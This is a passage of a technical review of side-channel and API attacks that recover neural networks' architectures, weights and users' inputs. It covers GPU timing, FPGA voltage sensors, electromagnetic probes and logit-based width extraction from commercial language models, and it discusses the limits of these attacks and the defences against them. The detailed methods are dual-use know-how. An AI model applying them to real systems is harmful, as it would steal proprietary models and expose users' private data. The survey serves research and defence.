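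Nazaraliyev and colleagues studied NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. After the GPU has accessed a block of data in the CPU's memory enough times, 256 by default, the driver moves the block into the GPU's own memory. Each MIG partition has its own computing units, but one driver handles these moves for all the partitions. If the victim's program is keeping the driver busy, for instance by starting up or allocating memory, the attacker's data take longer to move.

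The attacker repeatedly triggers such moves and times them. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded 100 traces of about 48 seconds for each of 20 language models. Their best classifier identified the correct model 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

They also trained a classifier on traces from CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on a GH200 rented from Lambda, a commercial provider, where it was 72 per cent accurate. The two machines had different versions of the driver and of NVIDIA's programming tools. This classifier used different features from the first, so the change of machine may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

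In the test across providers, the classifier relied on the burst of activity while a model loads. A commercial service may load a model once and keep it running for days, and an attacker who arrives after loading would miss the most useful part of the trace. The burst probably reflects the size of the weights and the way the software loads them, which helps the attacker recognise a model but reveals little about the settings of individual layers.

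NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider their finding a security issue, because the leakage is coarse and customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require the attacker and victim to share an NVLink connection. NVIDIA's point about coarse leakage is stronger when the target is a network's configuration, because the traces contain about 2,500 readings per second, or one every 0.4 milliseconds, and a layer in a small image network can finish in much less time.

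An attacker can learn something about a victim's GPU from a separate GPU in the same server. In the attack by Song and colleagues, the attacker's GPU repeatedly reads a small area of the server's main memory. When the victim's GPU writes to main memory, the two GPUs compete for the same memory controller, and the attacker's reads take longer. The delay depends on how fast the victim moves data and how many different memory pages it touches. At 4 gigabytes per second, spreading the data over a large area instead of a small one produced a clear delay, with a median of 80 nanoseconds.

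A signal that depends on how much memory is in use could in principle reveal something about a layer's size. Song and colleagues used such a signal to estimate the length of a language model's answers. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean the estimates ranked the answers by length perfectly. The attack failed on about a third of new victim processes because the attacker could not reliably tell where one answer ended and the next began.

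Some servers connect their GPUs directly, and an attacker can take measurements through these links. Motta describes earlier work by Dutta and colleagues in which a program on one GPU observed the cache of another over NVLink. They identified applications and, as a proof of concept, extracted some hyperparameters of a machine-learning workload. *NVBleed* (2025) measures traffic on the links themselves to distinguish ten deep-learning models from one another and from scientific programs. Its attacker and victim share a virtual machine, so the attacker is more likely to be a colleague or a compromised program than another cloud customer.

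### Voltage sensors on a shared FPGA

On an FPGA, the attacker can build a voltage sensor from the chip's own logic. Signals travel through a circuit more slowly when the voltage drops, and the voltage drops slightly when the victim's multipliers draw more current. The attacker builds a chain of simple logic elements, sends a signal into it and records how many elements the signal passes in a fixed time. If it normally passes 70 and now passes only 66, the victim's multipliers are probably drawing more current.

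According to Lomet and colleagues, researchers since about 2021 have used power or electromagnetic measurements to recover four kinds of information from FPGA accelerators: the accelerator's design, the network's layers and their settings, the network's weights, and users' inputs. Lomet and colleagues' own attack targets folding and number precision, which are part of the accelerator's design.

These sensors are much faster than the software measurements on GPUs. The one used by Lomet and colleagues takes 100 million readings per second, one at each tick of a 100 MHz clock. It would take 2,500 readings during a layer that lasts 25 microseconds, whereas the GH200 attack would usually take none. An attacker with such a sensor can therefore look for individual layers, and even for repeated steps within one.

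An attacker can install a sensor only if the operator puts two customers' circuits on the same FPGA, or if the victim includes an untrusted component in their own design. Lomet and colleagues note that design-checking tools can reject some older kinds of sensor, but that the chain described above is harder to block.

The laboratory setup was also easier to attack than a rented chip would be. Lomet and colleagues ran the accelerator and the sensor from synchronised clocks and started recording when the accelerator started. They discarded the beginning of each trace because a real attacker would be unlikely to start recording at exactly the right moment. The attacker would also have to find a way to synchronise the sensor with someone else's circuit.

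### Conditions outside the laboratory

In every experiment described here, the researchers put the attacker and the victim together themselves. In a large data centre, the attacker first has to reach the right machine. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) solves a small part of this problem. Slight differences in cache timing let a program recognise the individual GPU it is running on, even among GPUs of the same model. An attacker who rents GPUs repeatedly could therefore tell whether they had used one before, but not whether the victim is using it. The study included only two L40s, so it is unclear how well the method works in a large fleet.

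Finding the victim is much easier on a research server or a company cluster, where users often know who runs what. An attacker there can also more easily get the same type of GPU to train the classifiers on. Motta trained new classifiers for each of the three cards, because traces from one could not be used directly on another. Accuracy also fell noticeably when a GH200 ran another provider's software.

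Other tenants would add delays too. Motta ran one victim at a time, and Song and colleagues checked that no unrelated GPU jobs were running during their experiments. With three or four active neighbours, the attacker records their combined effect and must work out which delays the victim caused. A classifier trained on one victim at a time may give a confident but wrong answer. The attacker could record for longer and look for repeating patterns if the victim keeps running the same network. TEXAS already needs the victim to do this, since its two spy programs run one after the other.

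Batching, in which a server processes several requests together, also makes a layer's dimensions harder to infer. A batch of four images needs four times as many multiplications as one image. In the cache attack, four images with 56×56 output maps produce 12,544 matrix columns, as many as one image with a 112×112 map. An attacker who doesn't know the batch size can't distinguish the two cases by the number of columns, though the sizes of neighbouring layers may help.

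Servers for language models often change the batch as requests arrive and finish. Nazaraliyev and colleagues avoided this complication when estimating the length of prompts and answers by assuming that the victim processed one request at a time. The attack by Song and colleagues worked on models that sent data to main memory continuously, as can happen when a model doesn't fit in the GPU's own memory. It could not detect a usable signal from vLLM with LMCache, a realistic combination of serving software that moved data to main memory in short bursts.

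## From the configuration to the weights

An attacker who has recovered a network's configuration still needs to recover its weights or train new ones to copy what it has learned. Researchers have recovered all the weights of small networks running on simple microcontrollers. On GPUs, they have recovered the weights of only the first layer or two, usually with help that a real attacker might not have.

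### Why the structure usually comes first

Attackers search for weights the way they search for a smart card's key, by testing guesses against recorded power consumption or emissions. To predict the effect of a guess, they must know which input the chip multiplies by the weight, when it does so, and which products it has already added up.

Recovering the weights depends on knowing the network's structure. With 64 input maps, a 3×3 convolution adds up 576 products for each output value, and a 5×5 convolution adds up 1,600. An attacker who assumes the wrong kernel size will pair most weights with the wrong inputs, and no guess will fit well. The attacker also has to calculate the next layer's inputs from the weights already recovered, and a wrong stride or activation function would make those inputs wrong.

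The configuration alone is not enough to recover the weights, because it doesn't specify the order in which the chip adds the products. On an FPGA, that order depends partly on the folding parameters, and on a GPU it depends on the software.

On very simple chips, recovering the configuration and recovering the weights can overlap. *BlackJack* (2023), which reproduces the CSI-NN attack on microcontrollers, reports that the attack used the same correlations to find both the weights and the layer boundaries.

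### Correlation power analysis on a running sum

A chip computes a neuron's output by adding one product after another to a running sum:

zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢxᵢ + zᵢ, starting from z₀ = 0.

Here wᵢ is a weight, xᵢ is the input it multiplies, and zᵢ is the sum so far. If the attacker knows the inputs and all earlier weights, the only unknown in each step is wᵢ.

To turn a guess into a prediction, the attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that relates the numbers in the chip to its power consumption. In the Hamming-weight model, consumption rises with the number of 1s in the new sum's binary form. In the Hamming-distance model, it rises with the number of bits that change when the new sum overwrites the old one.

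Suppose the next weight is either 3 or 5. The attacker records four inferences with different inputs and uses the Hamming-distance model. The readings are in arbitrary units.

| Old sum | Input | New sum if the weight is 3 | Bits changed | New sum if the weight is 5 | Bits changed | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0001) | 1 | 4 (0100) | 2 | 6 (0110) | 3 | 21 |
| 4 (0100) | 2 | 10 (1010) | 3 | 14 (1110) | 2 | 29 |
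| 2 (0010) | 2 | 8 (1000) | 2 | 12 (1100) | 3 | 20 |
| 6 (0110) | 1 | 9 (1001) | 4 | 11 (1011) | 3 | 40 |

The readings have a correlation of 0.997 with the predictions for 3 and −0.11 with those for 5, so the attacker chooses 3 and moves on to the next weight. The Edge TPU attack used the same Pearson correlation to compare two recordings over a stretch of time, whereas this attack compares many inferences at the same moment in each.

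Real readings contain far more noise, so the attacker needs thousands or millions of inferences. There are also more candidate values, 256 for an 8-bit weight and about 35,000 for a 16-bit floating-point weight between −5 and 5.

The first weight of each sum is harder to identify when the old sum is zero. Candidates such as 3 and 6 then give the same predictions for every positive input, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing the number of 1s. Attackers can avoid this by guessing the first two weights together, which requires testing 65,536 combinations for 8-bit weights.

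### Microcontrollers and edge GPUs

*CSI Neural Network* (2018), the first version of the CSI-NN paper, describes an attack that recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights of a small, fully connected network. The attacker did not know the network's structure beforehand and only observed the ARM Cortex-M3 microcontroller running it. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, reports errors in the third decimal place of the recovered weights, and *BlackJack* reports a loss in classification accuracy of less than 1 per cent. The attack was easier because the microcontroller did one multiplication at a time, so few other calculations disturbed the signal.

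Weights are hard to extract from a GPU because it does many multiplications at once and its timing varies between runs. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless extracted them from two small NVIDIA computers for edge devices, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. The attacker knows the network's structure, has a second device with identical hardware, and can open the victim's device and measure it while it processes known inputs.

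The group first disassembled the code that NVIDIA's software generates to find the order of the additions. Then, on a device they controlled, they compared traces in which one weight stayed fixed with traces in which it varied. The points where the two sets differed showed when that weight leaked. They had to find these moments before they could run the correlation attack on them.

The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network, with random weights. On the Jetson Nano, which used 16-bit floating-point numbers, the group reports extracting 9,564 parameters from two layers with up to 20 million traces. Recording the traces took ten days, aligning them took one or two more, and computing each weight then took six minutes. At that rate, a million weights would take one computer over 11 years, though the work is easy to divide among many machines. The group writes that it lacked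 the computing resources to extract the full network, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

It is unclear which weights the figure of 9,564 covers. The text describes extracting "a kernel" from the first two layers, but Qaiss and colleagues, who later recreated the experiment in simulation, count only 1,152 weights in those layers, with 864 in the first and 288 in the second.

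On the Orin Nano, the group extracted 316 parameters from one layer with up to 3 million traces. The device used 8-bit weights, which have far fewer possible values, but its GPU multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the results in a single step. In deeper layers, each sum therefore depends on four unknown weights, with about 4.3 billion combinations. An attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs that make three of the four products zero. This is easy in the first layer, but Horvath and colleagues leave open whether it works in practice in deeper ones.

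### Tensor cores and a language model at one metre

*Kraken*, by several of the same researchers, attacks the Orin Nano's tensor cores. These circuits multiply small matrices and perform most of the computation in large networks on modern NVIDIA GPUs. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network with 8-bit weights. The attacker knew the network's structure and how the GPU's code computed the layer, and set three of every four inputs to zero.

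A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and in this layer each group multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. Horvath and his co-workers improved the attack by adding up the predicted bit changes for all 16 results. The sum matched the emissions much better than the prediction for a single result. The paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in another, but both are far below the millions that BarraCUDA needed. In one example, combining measurements from three moments when the GPU used the same weight reduced the number to about 10,000.

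The group also measured a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on an RTX 4090 graphics card from 100 cm away and through glass. They targeted one weight in each of the three matrices that produce the first layer's queries, keys and values. They assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights that each result depended on, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first for the query matrix, fifth for the key matrix and twelfth for the value matrix.

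This shows that information about weights reaches an antenna a metre away, but *Kraken* describes exploiting it as not yet practical. Without the seven known weights, the attacker would have to consider up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion, for each weight. They would also have to hold the other seven products constant. That is difficult with a language model, because the user chooses only the words, and the model converts each word into a fixed list of numbers.

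An attacker may not need to recover every weight. Many companies adapt a public language model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker who recognises the public model would only have to recover the added weights. But the group did not extract any LoRA weights.

The number of words or word fragments the model generated was much easier to read from the trace, because each one required a pass through the network that showed up as a separate block.

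### How parallel multiplication affects the attack

A probe close to the chip can measure one part of a GPU, but an attacker who measures the whole chip's power consumption records every multiplier at once. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) examines how many multipliers it takes to defeat such an attacker.

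Researchers built an array on an FPGA in which every unit computes a different neuron of the same fully connected layer. At each step, all units receive the same input and multiply it by different weights. With a single unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover its first two weights together. In a noise-free simulation, the attack worked until about 15 units ran in parallel. On the real chip, it failed at about eight units with 100,000 traces, even when the attacker knew the target unit's first seven weights and only had to find the eighth.

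Recording more traces may not help, because the other units process the same input as the target. Their power consumption partly rises and falls with the target's, so a wrong guess can fit the total better than the right one. If the units process different inputs, their contributions are independent and tend to average out over many traces.

Parallel hardware can therefore help or hinder the attacker. In Kraken's target, the parallel multiplications shared a weight, so all 16 results carried information about it. In the FPGA array, the multiplications shared an input but used different weights, which made each weight harder to recover.

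An attacker could still use a probe that picks up only a few units. Brosch and colleagues estimate the maximum at four on this FPGA, but caution that the limit may not apply to arrays that combine inputs and weights differently, such as the one in Google's TPU.

### Deeper layers without any noise

Peter Horvath, Lejla Batina and Yuval Yarom worked on both BarraCUDA and Kraken. With Qaiss and colleagues, they later studied how much of a complete, trained network an attacker could recover if measurement were perfect. Their simulated attacker knows the network's exact structure and sees the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of the relevant sums. The attacker recovers the weights in order, relying on earlier results, including any mistakes.

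For comparison, the group simulated the same attack on AES, the standard encryption cipher. The table shows how many traces the attacker needed to recover the AES key exactly, or to make a copy of each network that classified images as accurately as the original. The network figures use the Hamming-distance model.

| Target | Layers with weights | Secret values | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | not applicable | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 |
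| Small convolutional network | 8 | about 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million weights | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to affect the difficulty of recovering them more than size does. In VGG-11, approximately recovering the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The attempt on ResNet-18 failed in the second-to-last layer. That attempt used about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost over $5,000 to rent.

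One cause is that the data vary less as they pass through the network. A classifier discards most of the differences between two pictures of a cat, because it has to give the same answer for both. Correlation depends on these differences, because the attacker identifies a weight from how the sum changes with the inputs. In the extreme case, the activation function sets an input to zero in every recording, so the weight attached to that input never affects the trace.

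BarraCUDA's two layers were too shallow to reveal this problem. Horvath and colleagues had expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first ones. The random weights in that experiment also poorly represented trained ones. When Qaiss and colleagues gave the eight-layer network random weights between −5 and 5, its values exceeded the 16-bit format's maximum from the fourth layer onwards, and the attack failed completely.

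The attacker can offset part of the loss by using real photographs instead of random pixels, because photographs produce more varied responses in the deeper layers. A convolution also applies each weight at many positions in the image, so the attacker can choose the position where the inputs vary most. When the position was fixed, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

Rounding is the other cause. A 16-bit floating-point number stores only about three significant decimal digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. The gap is about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1, and about 0.008 between 8 and 16. Suppose the running sum is 8, the input is 1, and the candidate weights are 0.5 and the next possible value, about 0.5005. The exact sums would be 8.5 and 8.5005, but the chip rounds both to 8.5, so even an exact measurement of the new sum cannot distinguish the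 two weights.

An attacker has to find inputs for which neighbouring candidates for a weight give different sums, and such inputs become rarer as the sum grows. Neighbouring candidates gave the same sum for about half of the inputs at the second weight in a kernel, and for a share approaching 100 per cent at the last weights in long kernels. AES avoids this problem because it works with exact whole numbers and is designed so that a small change in the key changes the next value thoroughly.

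The Edge TPU and many other edge chips also use whole numbers, so this kind of rounding should not protect their weights. Qaiss and colleagues did not test networks with whole-number weights, but the loss of variety in deeper layers would probably affect those networks too.

### Exact and approximate copies

About 5,000 noise-free traces were enough to build a copy of the eight-layer network with the same accuracy, about 84 per cent, but even 150,000 did not give its exact weights. The copy needs far fewer traces because the rounding that hides a weight's exact value also makes a small error in it harmless. If weights of 0.5 and 0.5005 nearly always lead to the same sum, a copy with the wrong one will nearly always give the same answer as the original.

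Qaiss and colleagues tested this by changing one weight in a kernel by the smallest possible amount. Within a few additions, more than 80 per cent of the running sums matched the originals again. ReLU removes other errors when the wrong and correct values are both negative, because it sets both to zero. An approximate encryption key is useless, because a key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing.

One more damaging error is to recover a kernel with the sign of every weight reversed. This can happen when all the kernel's inputs are positive or zero, as they are directly after ReLU, because reversing the signs then leaves the predicted leakage almost unchanged. In the last layer, this error makes the copy consistently misclassify one category of image, and accuracy drops visibly. The attacker can find and correct it with a few labelled images from each category.

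An attacker who manages to recover only some layers can keep them and train the rest. In the experiments, this took less training data than training the whole network from scratch, and it needed less data as more layers were recovered.

### The same attack with realistic noise

Adding even a little noise to the simulation raised the number of traces the attack needed about a hundredfold. To find a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues recreated the BarraCUDA experiment and adjusted the noise until their results were consistent with the published ones. With 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered about 86 per cent of the first layer's weights and 76 per cent of the second's. But as in BarraCUDA, the attacker always received the correct values of all earlier weights.

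They then repeated the attack on a trained version of the same network, and the attacker had to use their own earlier results. With the same noise and number of traces, the attack recovered 33.9 per cent of the first layer's 864 weights exactly, and 1.74 per cent (5 of 288) of the second layer's.

These percentages count a weight as wrong even if it is off by the smallest possible amount, so they understate how close the recovered weights may be. The noise level is also an estimate, because the group could not read it directly from BarraCUDA's data. The simulated attacker used only one sum per weight instead of combining many, as Kraken does. Kraken's method could reduce the number of traces considerably, but Qaiss and colleagues doubt that better measurement and more traces will be enough for full recovery.

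### Why structure leaks more readily

A network's structure fixes the schedule of its computation, which repeats almost identically whatever the input. An attacker can therefore often read the structure from one trace, or average many traces to reduce noise. A weight's effect on the trace changes with the input, so to recover the weights the attacker has to compare traces from many inferences and know the input to each.

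A layer also produces a much larger signal than a weight does. On the Edge TPU, a layer's signal lasts thousands of samples, so a small shift in timing hardly hides it, whereas a weight affects a few bits for a moment. BarraCUDA's traces of a single layer contained 400,000 samples, and the attack required aligning millions of traces precisely enough to compare the moment at which each weight leaked.

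The possible values of a setting also usually differ more than those of a weight. A 5×5 kernel needs nearly three times as many multiplications as a 3×3 kernel, while neighbouring 16-bit weights differ by less than 0.1 per cent. Attackers confuse settings too when their values are almost as close together, as with layers of 963 and 965 nodes.

The gap between recovering a configuration and recovering weights is clearest in attacks from a distance. ModelSpy identified most layer settings from short recordings taken one metre away, whereas Kraken, measuring through glass, could not reliably identify even single weights from millions of recordings.

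## What a recovered design is worth

A recovered configuration contains no weights, so it can't classify a picture or answer a question. It helps an attacker most with fooling the victim's network, less with copying it, and sometimes with reading users' data.

### Fooling the victim's network

An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate which small changes to an input would best fool the network, and so make an adversarial example. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, calculate the changes on that, and hope that they also fool the victim's network. This works more often when the two networks have a similar structure.

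Xiao and colleagues tested how much the designs that ModelSpy had reconstructed from radio emissions helped. The five victims were AlexNet, VGG, ResNet-34, ResNet-101 and a Vision Transformer, which applies attention layers to pieces of an image. The group used 10,000 small test pictures from each of two public datasets, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) and CIFAR-100 (100 categories). It made the adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel once by the same small amount:

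x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the picture and L measures how wrong the surrogate's answer is. The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening a pixel would make the answer worse. The group set ε to 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The table shows how often the changed pictures fooled the victim.

| Victim | "Ensemble" of standard designs | ModelSpy's design | Exact design |
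|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 17% | 44% | 47% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 31% | 49% | 49% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 42% | 64% | 68% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 41% | 56% | 58% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 24% | 59% | 59% |
| Average, CIFAR-10 | 31% | 54% | 56% |
| Average, CIFAR-100 | 39% | 59% | 60% |

Xiao and colleagues report average improvements over ensemble surrogates of 22.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 per cent on CIFAR-100. These figures are percentage points; in relative terms, the success rate rose by about three-quarters on CIFAR-10 and by half on CIFAR-100. The claim that ModelSpy came within 4 per cent of the exact design also refers to percentage points. The largest shortfall was for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10.

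The ensemble baseline is weaker than its name suggests. In a normal ensemble attack, the attacker calculates each change against several surrogates at once, which tends to make it work on more victims. But all ten published ensemble figures equal the average success rate of the five single surrogates, rounded down. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the five rates are 47, 17, 11, 7 and 7 per cent, which average 17.8, and the published figure is 17. The comparison therefore seems to be with an attacker who picks one of the five designs at random, so it doesn't show how much a recovered design would add to a real ensemble attack.

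For some victims, knowing the network's family was enough. A ResNet-34 surrogate fooled ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 56 per cent of the time, as often as ModelSpy's reconstruction did. But none of the four convolutional surrogates fooled the Vision Transformer more than 20 per cent of the time, while the reconstruction fooled it 59 per cent of the time. An attacker who could only tell a transformer from a convolutional network would have had much of the benefit of a reconstruction.

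The surrogates were presumably also trained on the same public images as the victims. A carmaker's training images are private, so a surrogate for its network would differ from the original in training data as well as weights, and fewer of the adversarial examples might work.

### Copying what the network does

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model theft aimed at accuracy, where the stolen network must do the same job as well as the original, from theft aimed at fidelity, where it must give the same answers as the original, including the same mistakes.

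In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy's versions of VGG, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10. The copies' accuracy was within about one percentage point of the originals'. The group used the originals' training data, optimiser and number of training rounds, so the test shows that ModelSpy's small errors have little effect on a design's accuracy, but not that a thief without the data could produce an equally good copy.

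A thief without the victim's data could collect and label their own. But a published design trained on that data might perform about as well, in which case the stolen one adds little. The thief could also send inputs to the victim's network and train a surrogate on the outputs. That takes many queries and reasonably informative outputs, which many products don't give.

Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, writing for Computer Architecture Today in 2026, argues that attackers should aim for a copy that agrees with the original on the inputs they care about. He thinks they could use side channels to learn coarse facts about the weights, such as their signs or how many are zero, and then train the copy to make up for what is missing. He concedes that this usually assumes the attacker has part of the training data, which may not be practical. He also puts the cost of GPT-4 at more than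 $100 million. Someone who stole only the configuration of such a model would still have to pay for almost all of the training.

### Reading users' data

Knowing a network's structure can also help an attacker find the part of a trace that contains a user's data. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) shows a trace from a language model running on a small device. The trace has one long block while the model processes the prompt, a phase called prefill, and then a shorter block for each further token (a word or part of a word). The attackers could make out the model's parts within these blocks. They located the last layer, which scores every possible next token, and analysed only that part of the trace.

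The researchers recorded 120,750 traces while the model produced one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression". Every prompt in this set followed the same template, and their software triggered the oscilloscope. An attacker with someone else's device would have to find the right moment to record without that trigger.

In April 2026, Pankner and colleagues published an attack on the Edge TPU that recovered pictures instead of words. They measured the chip's emissions at high resolution and combined a neural network that generates images with a profiled attack, which learns from recordings made with known inputs. The attack reconstructed pictures processed by several network architectures. Edge devices often handle faces and medical images, so the result matters to users even if the network's design is public.

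A generative network tends to fill gaps with plausible detail, so a reconstructed face could look convincing and still be wrong in the features that identify the person.

A profiled attack that recovers a network's inputs normally needs recordings from the victim's network or a close match. An attacker who owns the same model of camera as the victim can make those recordings directly and may not need to know the network's design. An attacker who can't run the victim's network could rebuild it from a recovered configuration, but the copy would have different weights, which would change the recordings.

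*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) argues that an attacker often needs only one private attribute of the input or output rather than the whole input, and predicts such attributes from a device's emissions. With a medical scan, for example, the diagnosis could matter more to an attacker than the image.

Xiao and colleagues tested only adversarial examples, but they expect that a recovered design would also help with membership inference, which tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

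### The case for secrecy and the case against it

One argument for treating a network's structure as a valuable secret is that it can take a lot of computation to find. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a method that designs networks by automated trial and error, and their search used 800 GPUs for 28 days. A rival who can read the resulting design from a chip doesn't have to repeat the search. Kurian and colleagues cite this kind of saving as a motive for stealing hyperparameters. The argument is weaker now because later search methods need only a few days on a single GPU.

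Companies' behaviour is better evidence of what a design is worth. As Carlini and colleagues recount, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its report on the model, citing competition and safety. Google withheld the same details for PaLM 2. When Carlini's group worked out the width (hidden size) of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, OpenAI asked them not to publish it. A competitor would be interested in the width because it is a clue to the model's size, and so to what the model costs to run.

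Structure is also a step towards other attacks, both on the weights and with adversarial examples.

Rakin writes that most practical applications use some version of an existing model, such as GPT or Llama, so an attacker often only has to find out which one. The 18 networks in the Edge TPU experiment were also ready-made public designs. Developers of open-weight language models publish the configuration together with the weights, so a competitor can study effective designs without attacking anyone.

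These published designs are also similar to one another. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of language models with a formula that assumes every model has a Llama-style design. They find that it predicts the number of parameters to within a factor of ten or better, even for models built quite differently.

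One product differs from another mostly in its training data and weights. A hospital's tumour detector and a hobbyist's bird identifier could both be ResNet-50, with the same settings in nearly every layer.

The sceptics have the better evidence on copying, because a thief still needs data and training, and good designs are freely available. But hiding which design a network uses can be worthwhile even if that design is public, because someone may want to fool the network. The commercial case for secrecy is strongest for an unusual in-house design that performs better than the published ones.

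### Language models in data centres

Companies guard the designs of their large language models most closely, and these models run in data centres. Several features of these systems make a trace harder to interpret.

Batching hides a language model's width much as it hides the size of an image layer. In the decode phase, which follows prefill, the model produces one token per request at each step. The number of multiplications with a layer's weight matrices is proportional to the number of requests and to the square of the model's width, so a step with 64 requests takes as many multiplications as a step with 16 requests in a model twice as wide. Because the batch keeps changing, an attacker can't simply average over many steps.

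Operators also divide large models among GPUs. Suppose a model has a width of 8,192 and 64 attention heads, and eight GPUs share each layer. Each GPU handles eight heads, and an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix becomes 8,192 × 1,024 on each. If the operator instead gives successive layers to different GPUs, a probe near one GPU misses most of the layers. But sharing layers can also help the attacker, because the GPUs exchange partial results in every layer, and those exchanges could reveal where each layer begins and ends.

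If a layer in a mixture-of-experts model has 256 experts and uses 8 for each token, observing the work for a single request reveals the size of the active part but not the total size. If the chip processes 256 requests at once and the choices are spread evenly across experts, each expert is idle in about 0.03 per cent of steps. The experts' loads still differ each time, so even identical layers leave different traces.

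Guards and locked doors keep most people away from the hardware in data centres, but staff and contractors do enter these buildings, and an attacker who rents part of a machine doesn't have to. Pankner and colleagues' description of hardware-level attacks and model extraction as not feasible in data centres is therefore too strong.

A power meter for a whole rack mostly records how busy the service is. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a study for planning data-centre power supplies, reproduced the power use of language-model servers by modelling shifts between prefill, decode and idling. For most configurations, its median error in total energy was below 5 per cent. The power level within each state depended on the configuration. That might be enough for a rough fingerprint, but the study did not test whether models could be identified this way.

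Researchers have shown attacks under some of these conditions, but not all of them together:

- *Energon* (2025) recorded the power consumption of transformers on data-centre GPUs and found clear differences between configurations. It ran 100 inferences in a row on each model to imitate a busy server, which is more regular than a mixture of requests from many users.
- Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified language models on a rented cloud machine, but estimated the length of prompts and answers only for single requests to a model with 1 billion parameters.
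- *MoEcho* attacked a working mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek-V2 Lite, but to learn about users' text.
- *NVBleed* found leakage between two virtual machines through NVIDIA's fast GPU links. The attack across that boundary identified characters in 3D graphics, not neural networks.

None of these attacks recovered the layers and settings of a large model spread over many GPUs while it served mixed requests.

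### Recovering a model's width through its public interface

Carlini and colleagues measured the width of commercial language models using only the public interface (API) that customers use to send prompts and receive answers. They did not use any physical leakage.

The last layer of a language model turns a short list of internal numbers into a much longer list of scores, called logits, with one for each token in the vocabulary:

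z = W × g

Here g is the internal list, whose length is the model's width, W is the last layer's weight matrix, and z is the list of scores. If the width were 2 and the vocabulary had 5 tokens, every list of five scores would be a mixture of the same two columns of W, so a third prompt would add no independent information. On a real model, the attacker collects score lists until new ones add no independent information. For Pythia 1.4B, a public model, this happened at about 2,048 lists, matching its true width of 2,048.

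The APIs did not return full lists of scores. They showed the log probabilities of a few top tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score to make it more or less likely. The attacker gave four chosen tokens a large bias B so that they appeared in the top five beside a reference token R. The difference in score between token i and the reference is then

zᵢ − z_R = (yᵢ − B) − y_R,

where y stands for the log probabilities that the API returned. By repeating this for the whole vocabulary, the attacker gets the complete list.

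The attack recovered the widths of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, 1,024 and 2,048, for $1 and $2. Attacking the two GPT-3.5 models cost about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all the results. The group also recovered the weights of ada's and babbage's last layers, up to an unknown mathematical transformation, for $4 and $12. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers, and no immediate practical consequences of learning the last one.

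The Edge TPU attack recovers nearly all of a model's settings, whereas the API attack recovered only one. However, the API attack worked on models running on hardware that outsiders could not physically access.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers now reveal only the log probability of the token the model produced, and no longer accept a bias. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, suggest adding noise to the scores as a further defence. An attacker can average away independent noise by repeating a prompt, so the researchers calculate the noise from the model's internal state and a secret key, which gives the same prompt the same noise every time.

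Ellis and colleagues found that the newer restrictions still leave some information exposed. Their attack, NightVision, sends unusual prompts over and over until the model has produced many of the same tokens in response to different prompts. The log probabilities of those shared tokens give an estimate of the width. The attack then measures how long the model takes to start answering long prompts and fits the formula

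T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α,

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the prompt's length and d the width. The attacker learns β and α by timing models of known design.

On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimated number of layers and total size were off by about 53 per cent on average. The attack typically needs about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. The timing part needs only 10 million tokens, but the attacker must know how fast the service's hardware is. If the service ran twice as fast as the machines used for calibration, the model would appear to have half as many layers. The group tested the attack on models it ran itself, not on commercial services.

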